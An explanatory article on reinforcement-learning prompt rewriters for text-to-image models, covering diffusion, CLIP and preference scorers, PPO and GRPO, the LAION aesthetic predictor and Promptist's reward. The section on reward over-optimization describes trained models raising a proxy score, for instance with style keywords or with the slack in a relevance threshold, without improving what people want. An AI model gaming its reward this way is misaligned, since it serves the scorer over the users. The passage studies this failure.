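# Prompt optimizers trained by reinforcement learning for text-to-image aesthetics and relevance

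## How a prompt becomes an image, and how a language model is trained on a score

A prompt optimizer is a language model that rewrites a request for a picture before an image generator receives it. It turns the user prompt, which is usually short, into an optimized prompt, which is usually longer. In one example from *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022), the user prompt was "A rabbit is wearing a space suit". The optimizer kept those words and added "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation". Greg Rutkowski is a fantasy painter, and ArtStation is a website where illustrators post their portfolios. These additions are style keywords, which change the look of an image but not its subject.

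From 2022 on, researchers trained rewriters like this one by reinforcement learning. The rewriter rewords the prompt, the generator makes an image from it, and a program scores the image. Training then makes the rewriter more likely to produce wordings that lead to high scores. The scores are usually meant to measure how good the image looks and how well it matches the original request. People may not prefer the resulting images, and judging whether they do requires some knowledge of the generator, the scorers and the training method.

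### From text to image

The early rewriters supplied prompts to Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. Its design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise. During training, a program adds random noise ε to an image, and the network has to predict that noise from the corrupted version and the caption. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

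L = E ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here f is the network, zₜ is the image at noise level t, and c is the caption in numerical form. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

A second network, the text encoder, turns each token of the caption (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model of images and text (*DiG-IN*, 2023). The encoder has room for 77 tokens. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), the system cuts longer prompts and pads shorter ones to fit, so a keyword beyond the limit has no effect.

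The vectors reach the denoising network through layers called cross-attention. Each location in the half-finished image has a query vector, and each token has a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares the query with every key, turns the similarities into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the features at that location:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

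A patch where a dog is forming typically puts much of its weight on "dog". A word like "painting" doesn't correspond to a particular patch and can influence all of them. Stable Diffusion then uses classifier-free guidance to exaggerate the effect of the text. It predicts the noise with and without the prompt and amplifies the difference. The default guidance strength is 7.5, according to *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (2023).

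Every token, including padding, changes the mix, so two wordings of one request give two different images. What a token contributes depends on the captions in the training data, which people wrote for the web and not as instructions to a machine. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Preference Score v2* that a generator may not respond to "artstation" if it never trained on images captioned with that word. They found the word in 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts.

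Grammar affects the image less than one might expect. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) tested generators on sentences with small changes in word order and found that they tended to treat a prompt as a bag of separate words. Hao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the small capacity of text encoders like CLIP's. A comma-separated list of keywords suits such a system quite well.

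The same prompt also produces a different image from each new sample of noise, so comparing one image per prompt is a poor way to judge which wording is better.

### Scores that compare an image with a text

CLIP has a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector and an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training makes the vectors of a matching pair more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

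The CLIP score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues saw values from about 0 to 0.4 in *CLIPScore* (2021), so a gap of a few hundredths can matter. They also compared true captions with copies that had one noun swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time, so the score is a decent check on whether the right things are in the picture.

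The CLIP score is a much weaker guide to which picture people like. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ranked the output of six generators by eye and placed Stable Diffusion 1.4 fourth, although it had the highest average CLIP score.

Preference models are an attempt to do better. Their makers show people two or more images for the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and train a network to predict the pick. The network returns a single number for a prompt and an image. The number means little by itself. What counts is the gap between two images for the same prompt, which training converts into a probability:

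P(image 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁))

When two scores entered into this formula differ by 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring image. Three such models appear repeatedly in work on prompt optimizers.

- PickScore is a version of CLIP that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned on 583,747 choices by users of a free image-making website, each judging images for a prompt of their own.
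- ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model. Xu and colleagues trained it on comparisons by hired annotators, who produced 136,892 of them over 8,878 DiffusionDB prompts.
- HPSv2 is again a fine-tuned CLIP. Wu and colleagues drew on 798,090 choices by 57 contractors, after using ChatGPT to strip most style words out of the prompts.

The table gives the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicts correctly. It includes the aesthetic predictor, a small model that estimates from the image alone how people would rate its looks. The Pick-a-Pic figures come from Kirstain and colleagues, and the rest come from Wu and colleagues.

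| Judge | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPSv2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| HPSv2 | not tested | 65.7 | 83.3 |
| Another person | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 |

Random guessing scores 56.8 on the Pick-a-Pic test, because of how it counts ties, and 50 on the others. Each preference model does best, or nearly so, on its own makers' test, and Wu and colleagues tuned HPSv2's settings on the same test where it scores 83.3. That test is also easier than the others because it compares images from nine generators of very uneven quality. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, an older model, but 65% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

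Scoring images for a prompt optimizer is the hard version of the task, because both images come from the same generator. The closest match is the ImageReward test, which uses only Stable Diffusion images. The best scorer is right on that test about two-thirds of the time, and people agree with each other no more often than that. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes scores the prettier image higher than the one that follows the prompt.

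### Training on examples, then on scores

Most rewriters begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers collect pairs of a plain prompt x and an engineered prompt y, and train an existing language model to give y a high probability when the input is x. The loss is −log p(y|x), averaged over the pairs. This teaches the model the form of an engineered prompt, including its keywords. But the loss doesn't depend on the images, so a prompt that produced a dull image counts as much as one that produced a fine image.

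Reinforcement learning trains the rewriter using the images its prompts produce. The method comes from work on chatbots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, collected human comparisons of its outputs, and then used those preferences as a reward. In each round of training a prompt rewriter, the rewriter samples a rewrite y of the user's prompt x, and the generator draws y. The image is then scored, with relevance measured against x rather than y, because otherwise the rewriter could get a top relevance score by asking for something else. Finally, the rewriter's weights are adjusted to make y more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad.

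One might hope for a more direct route. Neural networks normally learn by gradients: calculus shows how each weight should move to raise the score. But the rewriter's output is a string of discrete words. A prompt either contains "artstation" or it doesn't, and there is no slightly-more-artstation for a derivative to act on. Even past that break, the gradient would have to run back through every denoising step, and a generator behind a company's paid interface offers no access to its insides. Reinforcement learning avoids all this, which is why Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, recommend it for goals such as aesthetic quality that have no usable derivative. It needs only the score and the rewriter's own probabilities:

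gradient = E [ A · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Here π is the rewriter, and the advantage, A, measures how much better y scored than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, treats SFT as a special case of the same scheme, in which the multiplier is 1 for every example.

Left alone, this procedure can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual guard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model π₀. The rewriter then maximizes

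E [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

where r is the score and β sets the price. Averaged over the rewriter's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hao and colleagues set β to 0.2, and so did Rosenman, Lal and Howard (2023), in *NeuroPrompts*.

Suppose training makes a certain ending 100 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty lowers the reward by 0.92 points each time the model writes that ending. If the starting model already wrote an ending 30% of the time and training raises that to 90%, the penalty is only 0.22 points. A model fine-tuned on engineered prompts already writes popular style keywords often, so the penalty does little to stop it from writing them nearly always.

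The two common algorithms differ mainly in how they decide what score to expect. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and the advantage is roughly the reward minus the prediction. It also limits each step: *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective that removes the incentive to push the probability of an output beyond a set ratio, say 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value, in one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

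Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the rewriter produces four versions of "a cat on a roof", and their images score 5.2, 5.6, 6.0 and 6.4. The mean is 5.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.45. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training makes the last two versions more likely and the first two less likely. If the scores had been 5.80, 5.81, 5.82 and 5.83, the advantages would have been the same. Because of the division, tiny differences that may come only from the random starting noise affect training as much as large ones.

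GRPO saves memory by dropping the value model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it holds two sets of weights where PPO holds three, but it often uses far more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. For a prompt rewriter, each sample requires generating at least one more image, which offsets some of the saving. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

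### Reward over-optimization

This training raises a score that approximates what people like, but the score can stop tracking their preferences when a model is trained hard to maximize it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this failure. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the study used a large reward model in place of human judges to label comparisons, and trained smaller models to imitate it. It then trained language models to raise the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

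In their runs, the popular KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, as stopping training early would, but did not improve the true score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report that limiting the distance is still the consensus remedy, and they work out how far it is safe to go. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the scorer and K is the divergence allowed. Because of the logarithm, improving the scorer with more data helps only a little. Going from 50,000 comparisons to 500,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by about 10%, ignoring constants.

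Both experiments used text. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, consider image scorers more vulnerable to this kind of exploitation than text scorers.

Aouad and colleagues define over-optimization strictly, as the stretch where the score rises while true quality falls. For prompt optimizers, it is more useful to define it broadly, as raising an automatic score without improving what its makers built it to measure. This includes adding a keyword that raises the score but leaves people indifferent.

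A keyword such as "trending on artstation" exploits a scorer if it raises the score without pleasing the people whose ratings the score predicts. If it produces pictures that those people rate higher, the scorer is working as intended, even if the prompt looks silly. The raters differ from scorer to scorer, and a website user who wanted a plain photograph of a wet roof may not share the taste of 57 contractors. If a keyword pleases the raters but annoys that user, the problem is the developers' choice of raters, which a better predictor of the same ratings would not fix.

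## Style keywords and the first aesthetic scorer, 2021 to 2022

Style keywords are older than Stable Diffusion. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and hobbyists soon used it to generate images. They paired it with a separate image generator and ran a program that adjusted the generator's input over hundreds of steps to raise the CLIP score between the image and the prompt. From about April the usual generator was VQGAN, and the combination was called VQGAN+CLIP. Because the program maximized the match with the whole prompt, any phrase in it, including a style keyword, became part of the target.

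In the spring of 2021, a user on the chat server of EleutherAI, an online group of AI researchers, noticed that the words "rendered in unreal engine" made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for making 3D video games. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, an early history of the scene, CLIP had probably seen many game images with that phrase in the caption, so adding it to a prompt made the picture look more like those images. By the end of May, when arankomatsuzaki (2021) posted about it on Twitter, people were calling it the "unreal engine trick". Soon they were combining such phrases. One user described a small hut in a blizzard and ended the prompt with "trending on artstation | unreal engine".

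In the mid-2021 AI Weirdness blog post *The art of asking nicely*, Janelle Shane kept one subject, a herd of sheep on a green hillside, and changed the words around it. Adding "Amazing awesome and epic" made the picture noticeably better. The most effective ending, "dramatic atmospheric ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper", produced recognizable mountains in dramatic light but did not improve the sheep. With "Award winning National Geographic Photography", the cliffs looked good, but the sheep looked like people crawling under green blankets.

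Artists' names had a similar effect. In another AI Weirdness post, *My favorite nonexistent painter*, Shane singled out James Gurney, who painted the *Dinotopia* books and is unusually prolific online.

### Six kinds of prompt modifier

Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, sorted these phrases into types. From October to December 2021 Oppenlaender made 885 images with VQGAN+CLIP and followed the people who shared their prompts on Twitter, revising the list until new prompts no longer added anything to it. It has six types:

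- Subject terms name what the picture should show, such as "an old car in a meadow".
- Style modifiers name a medium, a period or an artist, such as "oil painting" or "by Francisco Goya".
- Image prompts are pictures that the user supplies as a guide to subject or style.
- Quality boosters are meant to make any picture better. Examples are "trending on artstation", "masterpiece" and "highly detailed".
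- Repeating terms restate the subject to strengthen it, as in "space whale. a whale in space".
- Magic terms, such as "feel the sound", have little to do with the subject and add surprise.

Style keywords include both style modifiers and quality boosters, and the line between the two is blurry. Oppenlaender gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, whose name should be a style modifier, but people often used it as a quality booster because it produced detailed, richly textured images. Oppenlaender also noted that adding more words may add detail to the picture but makes the subject harder to control.

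The taxonomy records what users did and believed, but Oppenlaender did not measure whether the boosters worked. At least one of the explanations also looks wrong. Oppenlaender attributes the benefit of repeated words to language models' tendency to get stuck in loops when generating text, but CLIP's text encoder doesn't generate text.

A keyword's popularity is poor evidence too, because many users copied their keywords from the software's own examples. Disco Diffusion, another early generator, came with a default prompt about a lighthouse that ended "by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade, Trending on artstation". *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) reports that the introductory guides for early Stable Diffusion recommended similar phrases. In DiffusionDB, the collection of Stable Diffusion prompts from 2022, "artstation" was the second most frequent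 phrase and "trending on artstation" the fourth. Rutkowski's name appeared in 9.58% of the prompts that mentioned any person, and the next most common name, that of the illustrator James Jean, appeared in 1.43%.

McCormack and colleagues also compared prompts for Midjourney, a commercial generator, from mid-2022 and late 2023. Both ArtStation phrases were in the top ten in 2022 but had dropped out by late 2023. The researchers think newer generators no longer needed these phrases. Their samples also grew from 1,681 to 34,429 users, so a change in who was writing the prompts could explain some of the decline.

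Some users ran their own tests. For *Promptify*, Brade, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed six Stable Diffusion users. One kept a collection of effective keywords and tested each new candidate by generating one set of images with it and one without. All six generated batches of 30 to 50 images to find a good one because the results varied so much between samples. Another interviewee complained that tools for finding or writing prompts kept producing one particular style, and had resorted to filtering the prompts by keyword.

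### A search with human judges

In *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022) searched the 100 most popular keywords from the Stable Diffusion chat server for the combination of up to 15 that people found most attractive. Because there are about 300 quadrillion such combinations, they used a genetic algorithm, a search method that creates new candidates from the best ones so far.

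Each candidate set was a string of 100 ones and zeros, with one digit per keyword. The search started with an empty set and a set of the 15 most popular keywords. In each round, the program took the two highest-ranking sets and swapped a random stretch of their strings. It then flipped each digit with a probability of 1%, which added or removed one keyword on average. The annotation budget covered 56 sets.

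So that people could rank every keyword set, the program added each one to 60 plain descriptions, ten each of portraits, landscapes, buildings, interiors, animals and other subjects, and Stable Diffusion drew four images for each. Workers on Toloka, a crowdsourcing site, saw the plain description with four images from one keyword set on the left and four from another on the right, and picked the better-looking group. Showing four images at a time reduced the effect of a single lucky sample. In all, 12,724 workers judged 597,830 pairs. To catch careless workers, Pavlichenko and Ustalov mixed in images from DALL-E Mini, a much weaker generator. Workers chose the Stable Diffusion images over these 84% of the time.

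For each description, Pavlichenko and Ustalov turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which scores each set using the same formula as the preference models. They then averaged each set's rank over the descriptions, with 56 as the best and 1 as the worst. To check whether the results held beyond the 60 descriptions used in the search, they repeated the ranking on 12 new ones.

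| Keyword set | Average rank, 60 search descriptions | Average rank, 12 new descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No keywords | 3.50 | 5.42 |
| The 15 most popular | 14.25 | 12.50 |
| Best in the search | 43.60 | 38.00 |
| Best on the new descriptions | 39.32 | 46.00 |

Keywords clearly helped. Images made without them ranked near the bottom, and images made with the 15 popular keywords ranked higher but still far below the best sets. The set that won the search also did well on the new descriptions, though another set beat it, which is unsurprising when 56 sets are compared on only 12 descriptions.

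The winning set has 13 keywords. Four describe detail ("highly detailed", "high detail", "intricate sharp details" and "intricate") and two describe light ("studio lighting" and "dramatic lighting"). The other seven are "trending on artstation", "octane render", "concept art", "hyper realistic", "smooth", "colorful background" and "cinematic". Eight of the 13 were among the popular 15, and the five new ones mostly concern detail, realism, light and color. The winning set leaves out popular keywords such as "digital painting", "illustration" and plain "artstation".

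Pavlichenko and Ustalov then trained a random forest model to predict a set's rank from its keywords. The most important keyword was "colorful background", which was only 27th in popularity. They contrast it with widely used keywords such as "trending on artstation". A keyword counts as important if it helps to predict the rank, even if it does so by making images worse. The measure can also miss a useful keyword if nearly every set contains it, because there are then few sets without it for comparison. This may have happened to "trending on artstation", since the search began from the 15 most popular keywords.

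These comparisons are good evidence that people liked what style keywords did to Stable Diffusion's images in 2022. But the workers chose the more attractive group of images, not the one that better matched the description. The descriptions came from Reddit and Lexica, a site for browsing prompts. They tend toward unusual subjects such as three-headed dogs, alien spaceships and steampunk greenhouses, so the ranking may not hold for plainer requests.

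The search also produced the same list for all subjects. A rewriter can choose different words for a portrait and a landscape, and comparing it with a good fixed list would show whether this helps.

### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

Ranking 56 keyword sets took almost 600,000 human choices. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every image it uses, and paying people to rate each one would be too slow and expensive. By the summer of 2022, LAION offered a free substitute for human ratings. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, founded the nonprofit in 2021 to build open datasets. Its dataset LAION-5B lists 5.86 billion images from the web with their captions, and LAION wanted to pick out the good-looking ones.

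*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes models that predict people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The first version was trained on about 5,000 ratings, and LAION found the images it scored above 8 "very artistic". The name "LAION-Aesthetics Predictor" usually refers to the second version, which was trained on far more data.

The predictor is remarkably simple. It computes the score from the image's CLIP vector, a list of 768 numbers, and nothing else. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* contains a copy of the model with five layers. Neural networks normally have a nonlinear function between layers, but in this code it is switched off. Each layer then only multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, and five such steps in a row are equivalent to one:

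score = w · v + b

Here v is the image's CLIP vector, scaled to length one, w is a fixed list of 768 weights, and b is a constant. An image therefore scores higher the more closely its vector points in the direction of w. Schuhmann also tried nonlinear versions, some of which had slightly lower prediction errors. Schuhmann and colleagues chose the linear one because they thought it gave the best-looking results when sorting the images of LAION-5B.

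In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used code, datasets, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video to work out how Schuhmann built the predictor. The predictor's training data came from three very different collections.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of all images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
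| Source of the images | Photography contests | AI image generators | LAION-5B |
| Raters | Users of the contest website | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |

The photographs and votes in AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) come from dpchallenge.com, an English-language contest site, and date from 2002 to 2012. Members voted on how good a photograph was for the theme of its contest, so a 6 in a contest about skies isn't equivalent to a 6 in a contest about fear. Contests with unpleasant themes tended to get lower scores. The photographs on which voters disagreed most were often unconventional, but the predictor learned only from the average vote, which doesn't record disagreement.

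Simulacra Aesthetic Captions came from a chat bot that let volunteers generate images and rate them. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. According to the dataset's documentation, most participants were probably in the United States and Europe, and their taste would lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". LAION added the logos collection to help the predictor judge images that contain text.

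AVA accounts for more than 99% of the individual ratings but only 60% of the images. Schuhmann included each collection once, citing subjective taste. As a result, one enthusiast's rating of a generated image could count as much in training as the average of 200 votes on a photograph.

A gain of half a point near 6 on the predictor's 1-to-10 scale is large, because few images score that high. Schuhmann ran the predictor on the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B with English captions. About 600 million (a quarter) scored 5 or higher, 12 million (half of one percent) scored 6 or higher, and 625,000 (about one in 3,800) scored 6.5 or higher.

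### Which pictures score high

To find out what kinds of images the predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues examined three sets of images. The first was LAION's selection of 1.2 billion web images scoring at least 4.5. They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose artists mostly worked between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. In each set, they compared images scoring above and below 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality in computer vision research.

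The table gives a selection of the results for WikiArt, with percentages worked out from the counts of Taylor and colleagues.

| Group | Median score | Images at 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscapes | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Illustrations | 5.36 | 0.6% |
| Abstract paintings | 4.94 | 0% |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 5.87 | 5.9% |
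| Cubism | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 0.1% |
| Edouard Cortès | 7.09 | 97.2% |
| Antoine Blanchard | 6.94 | 98.8% |
| Pablo Picasso | 5.51 | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 5.17 | 0% |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the WikiArt images and 73% of those scoring 6.5 or higher. Cityscapes reach that score most often, at 11.7%, which may be partly due to Cortès and Blanchard, two painters of French city scenes who together have 376 images in the high-scoring group. If all their paintings count as cityscapes, removing them lowers the cityscape rate to about 3.9%, roughly the same as for landscapes.

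Only 177 images in the museum's collection scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors and 15 photographs. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige account for 55 of them. No image from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art scored that high, and Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces Western taste.

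The museum scores only weakly support that conclusion, because those departments hold many objects and almost all the high scores went to flat pictures. In European sculpture and decorative arts, one of 37,709 images scored above 6.5. The median there was 4.72, nearly the same as the 4.71 for the department covering Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that medium may explain part of the pattern. Comparing paintings with paintings would better separate medium from culture.

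They also compared the captions of high-scoring web images with those of the whole selection. Captions mentioning women appeared among the high scorers more often than chance would predict, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people less often. Shops, stock photo agencies and general web hosts dominate the full selection. Among images scoring above 6.5, there are proportionally many more from sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, Flickr and 500px.

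The predictor gives higher scores to flat pictures of recognizable scenes and people, and lower scores to abstraction and photographs of objects. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it would be better described as a measure of photorealism, but that description doesn't fit their results as well. Impressionist paintings score as well as realist ones, and the museum's European paintings have a higher median score than its photographs, 5.73 against 5.40.

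### One predictor at both ends

LAION gave its selections to Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser's team, which trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on the images scoring 5 or higher. The small predictor that helped choose these training images later scored the generator's output too, as the aesthetic part of the reward for Promptist. Promptist is the rewriter that added Greg Rutkowski's name to the prompt for a rabbit in a space suit.

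Schuhmann lists Stable Diffusion among the generators behind the Simulacra images, so the predictor learned partly from images made by early versions of the system whose output it would later score.

The tastes of the same contest photographers and few hundred AI enthusiasts shaped both Stable Diffusion's training images and this predictor's scores, so a high score is not independent confirmation that Stable Diffusion has made a good picture. But the cut-off at 5 was loose, and the hundreds of millions of training images that passed it varied widely in score. A keyword can still raise the score if it tended to appear in the captions of the better-scoring images.

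### Does the predictor favor ArtStation?

The predictor's origins don't establish that it favors ArtStation-style art, or that rewriters learned to write "artstation" for that reason. Some evidence suggests that it does favor this style. The Simulacra raters leaned toward fantasy, and DeviantArt, another site full of digital art, is a leading source of high-scoring images. But on WikiArt, illustrations score well below landscapes and portraits. Neither finding is conclusive. Most WikiArt artists worked long before digital painting existed, and an ArtStation picture may be a realistic landscape or portrait in dramatic light, the sort of subject that scores well.

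*31st August 2022* (Willison, 2022) describes a searchable index that Andy Baio and Simon Willison built of 12 million LAION training images with aesthetic scores of 6 or higher. It held 6,292 images from ArtStation's own site and another 2,740 from elsewhere with "artstation" in the caption, together less than one in a thousand. The predictor might score such images poorly, or LAION might have had few of them. Finding out which would require the share of ArtStation images among those with lower scores.

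Only 15 captions in the index mentioned Rutkowski, the most popular name in DiffusionDB. Much of his name's effect may come from the text encoder, which OpenAI had already trained on a different collection of captioned images.

For a prompt optimizer, whether adding "trending on artstation" to a prompt raises the score of the resulting Stable Diffusion image matters much more than whether the predictor ranks ArtStation pictures above other art. The phrase could raise the score even if the predictor scored ArtStation pictures no higher than other art, because it could turn a flat, dull picture into a well-lit one. The direct test is to generate images from the same prompts and starting noise, with and without the phrase, and compare the scores. Showing people both versions would then test whether they prefer the higher-scoring pictures.

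## Promptist (2022), trained on aesthetics and relevance

Hao and colleagues used a similar comparison to train Promptist. A program scored the aesthetics of images made from the original prompt and from the rewritten one. The reward was the rewritten prompt's score minus the original's, with a penalty if the new images matched the request poorly. The work came out of Microsoft Research in 2022, and they presented it in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

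Training began with supervised fine-tuning, which was enough to teach the model to write "artstation", and continued with reinforcement learning.

### Working backward from finished prompts

A site like Lexica shows only the prompt that the user finally sent, not the plain version that fine-tuning also needs. Hao and colleagues collected 90,000 engineered prompts from Lexica and made up plausible plain versions. Most of the prompts had a subject, which the researchers call the main content, and some style keywords, such as artists' names. One example is "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail, concept art, dramatic, fantasy, pixiv". Dieselpunk is a style of science fiction that borrows from the machines of the 1920s to 1940s, and Pixiv is a Japanese website for illustrators. The researchers made four plain prompts from this one:

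- The first is the main content alone, "dieselpunk blue wolf with fuzzy tail".
- The second is the main content with a random selection of the keywords, in this case just "dramatic".
- For the third, OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002 rephrased the main content. It wrote a sentence about a blue wolf that "looks like it belongs in a dieselpunk setting".
- For the fourth, the same model rephrased the whole engineered prompt. It described the wolf in ordinary English and added that the picture "could be from a fantasy or dramatic piece of artwork".

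Each plain version became the input of one pair, with the original Lexica prompt as the output, which gave 360,000 pairs. The variety matters because some users type fragments and others type full sentences. As a check, Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a model without the extra versions, and it earned lower rewards on both Lexica prompts and ordinary photo captions.

A model can't infer from the words "blue wolf with fuzzy tail" that the engineered prompt ended in "pixiv" rather than "artstation". From such pairs, it can learn at most how often each keyword follows each kind of subject, so when it produces the most probable rewrite, it tends to use the keywords that were most popular on Lexica. This is the simplest explanation for the "artstation" in Promptist's output, which the model would have learned before its training involved any images or scores.

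The language model is the smallest GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Another version of the paper gives the size as 1.5 billion parameters, but a model that large would need about 6 GB at the usual four bytes per parameter. The weights file for Microsoft's *Promptist* is only 510 MB, so the released rewriter must be the small model.

Fine-tuning ran for 15,000 steps of 256 pairs, nearly 11 passes through the data, and took three hours on four V100 GPUs. Hao and colleagues then picked a checkpoint that slightly underfit the pairs. They wanted the model to keep some variety in its rewrites, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen wordings that the model already sometimes produces.

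### The reward

The reward for a rewrite has three parts:

reward = aesthetic gain + relevance − 0.2 · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

aesthetic gain = aes(y) − aes(x)

relevance = average over images of min(20 · CLIP − 5.6, 0)

As before, x is the user prompt, y is the rewrite, π is the rewriter and π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The term aes(y) is the average aesthetic score of images made from y, and aes(x) is the same for x. The CLIP term is the CLIP score between an image made from y and the prompt x.

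The aesthetic gain measures improvement over what the user would have got without help. Subtracting aes(x), the score for the original prompt, makes rewards comparable across subjects. A prompt for a city street might start at 6.0 and a prompt for an abstract pattern at 4.9, and without the subtraction the street prompt would get a higher reward even if rewriting improved both equally. The subtraction doesn't change which rewrite of a given prompt is best, because aes(x) is the same for all of them.

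Promptist probably used the version of the aesthetic predictor that Schuhmann trained on all three collections, although Hao and colleagues describe it as a linear model trained on AVA, the collection of contest photographs. The documentation for the predictor they link to, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, uses the three-collection version as its example, in a file whose name begins "sac+logos+ava1". IQA-PyTorch loads the same file by default. The documentation also offers AVA data for download, which may be why Hao and colleagues mention only AVA.

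The relevance term is the smaller of zero and 20 × CLIP score − 5.6, so images with a CLIP score of 0.28 or higher get zero. Below 0.28, each drop of 0.01 subtracts 0.2 points, so an image at 0.25 gets −0.6 and an image at 0.20 gets −1.6.

Below the threshold, a rewrite that lowers the CLIP score by 0.01 still increases the total reward if it raises the aesthetic score by more than 0.2 points. Above the threshold, losing relevance carries no penalty. If the user's original prompt would produce an image that scores 0.33, a rewrite can lower the score to 0.28 without penalty, which is a large drop for a CLIP score.

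Hao and colleagues chose the formula to suit the usual range of CLIP scores. They wanted the rewriter to focus on aesthetics once relevance was reasonable, and they judged that images scoring around 0.26 were relevant enough. The formula is slightly stricter than that, since an image at 0.26 still loses 0.4 points.

The last part is the KL penalty, a weak restraint on keywords like "artstation" that the fine-tuned model already wrote often.

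### One round of training

Reinforcement learning needs only user prompts, because the rewriter produces its own outputs. Hao and colleagues used about 1.24 million prompts: 600,000 from DiffusionDB with the style keywords removed, 600,000 captions from COCO (everyday photographs that people described in plain sentences), and 40,000 labels from ImageNet-21k (images sorted by what they show). They randomly changed the capitalization of the first letter and added periods to some prompts so that the rewriter wouldn't depend on such details.

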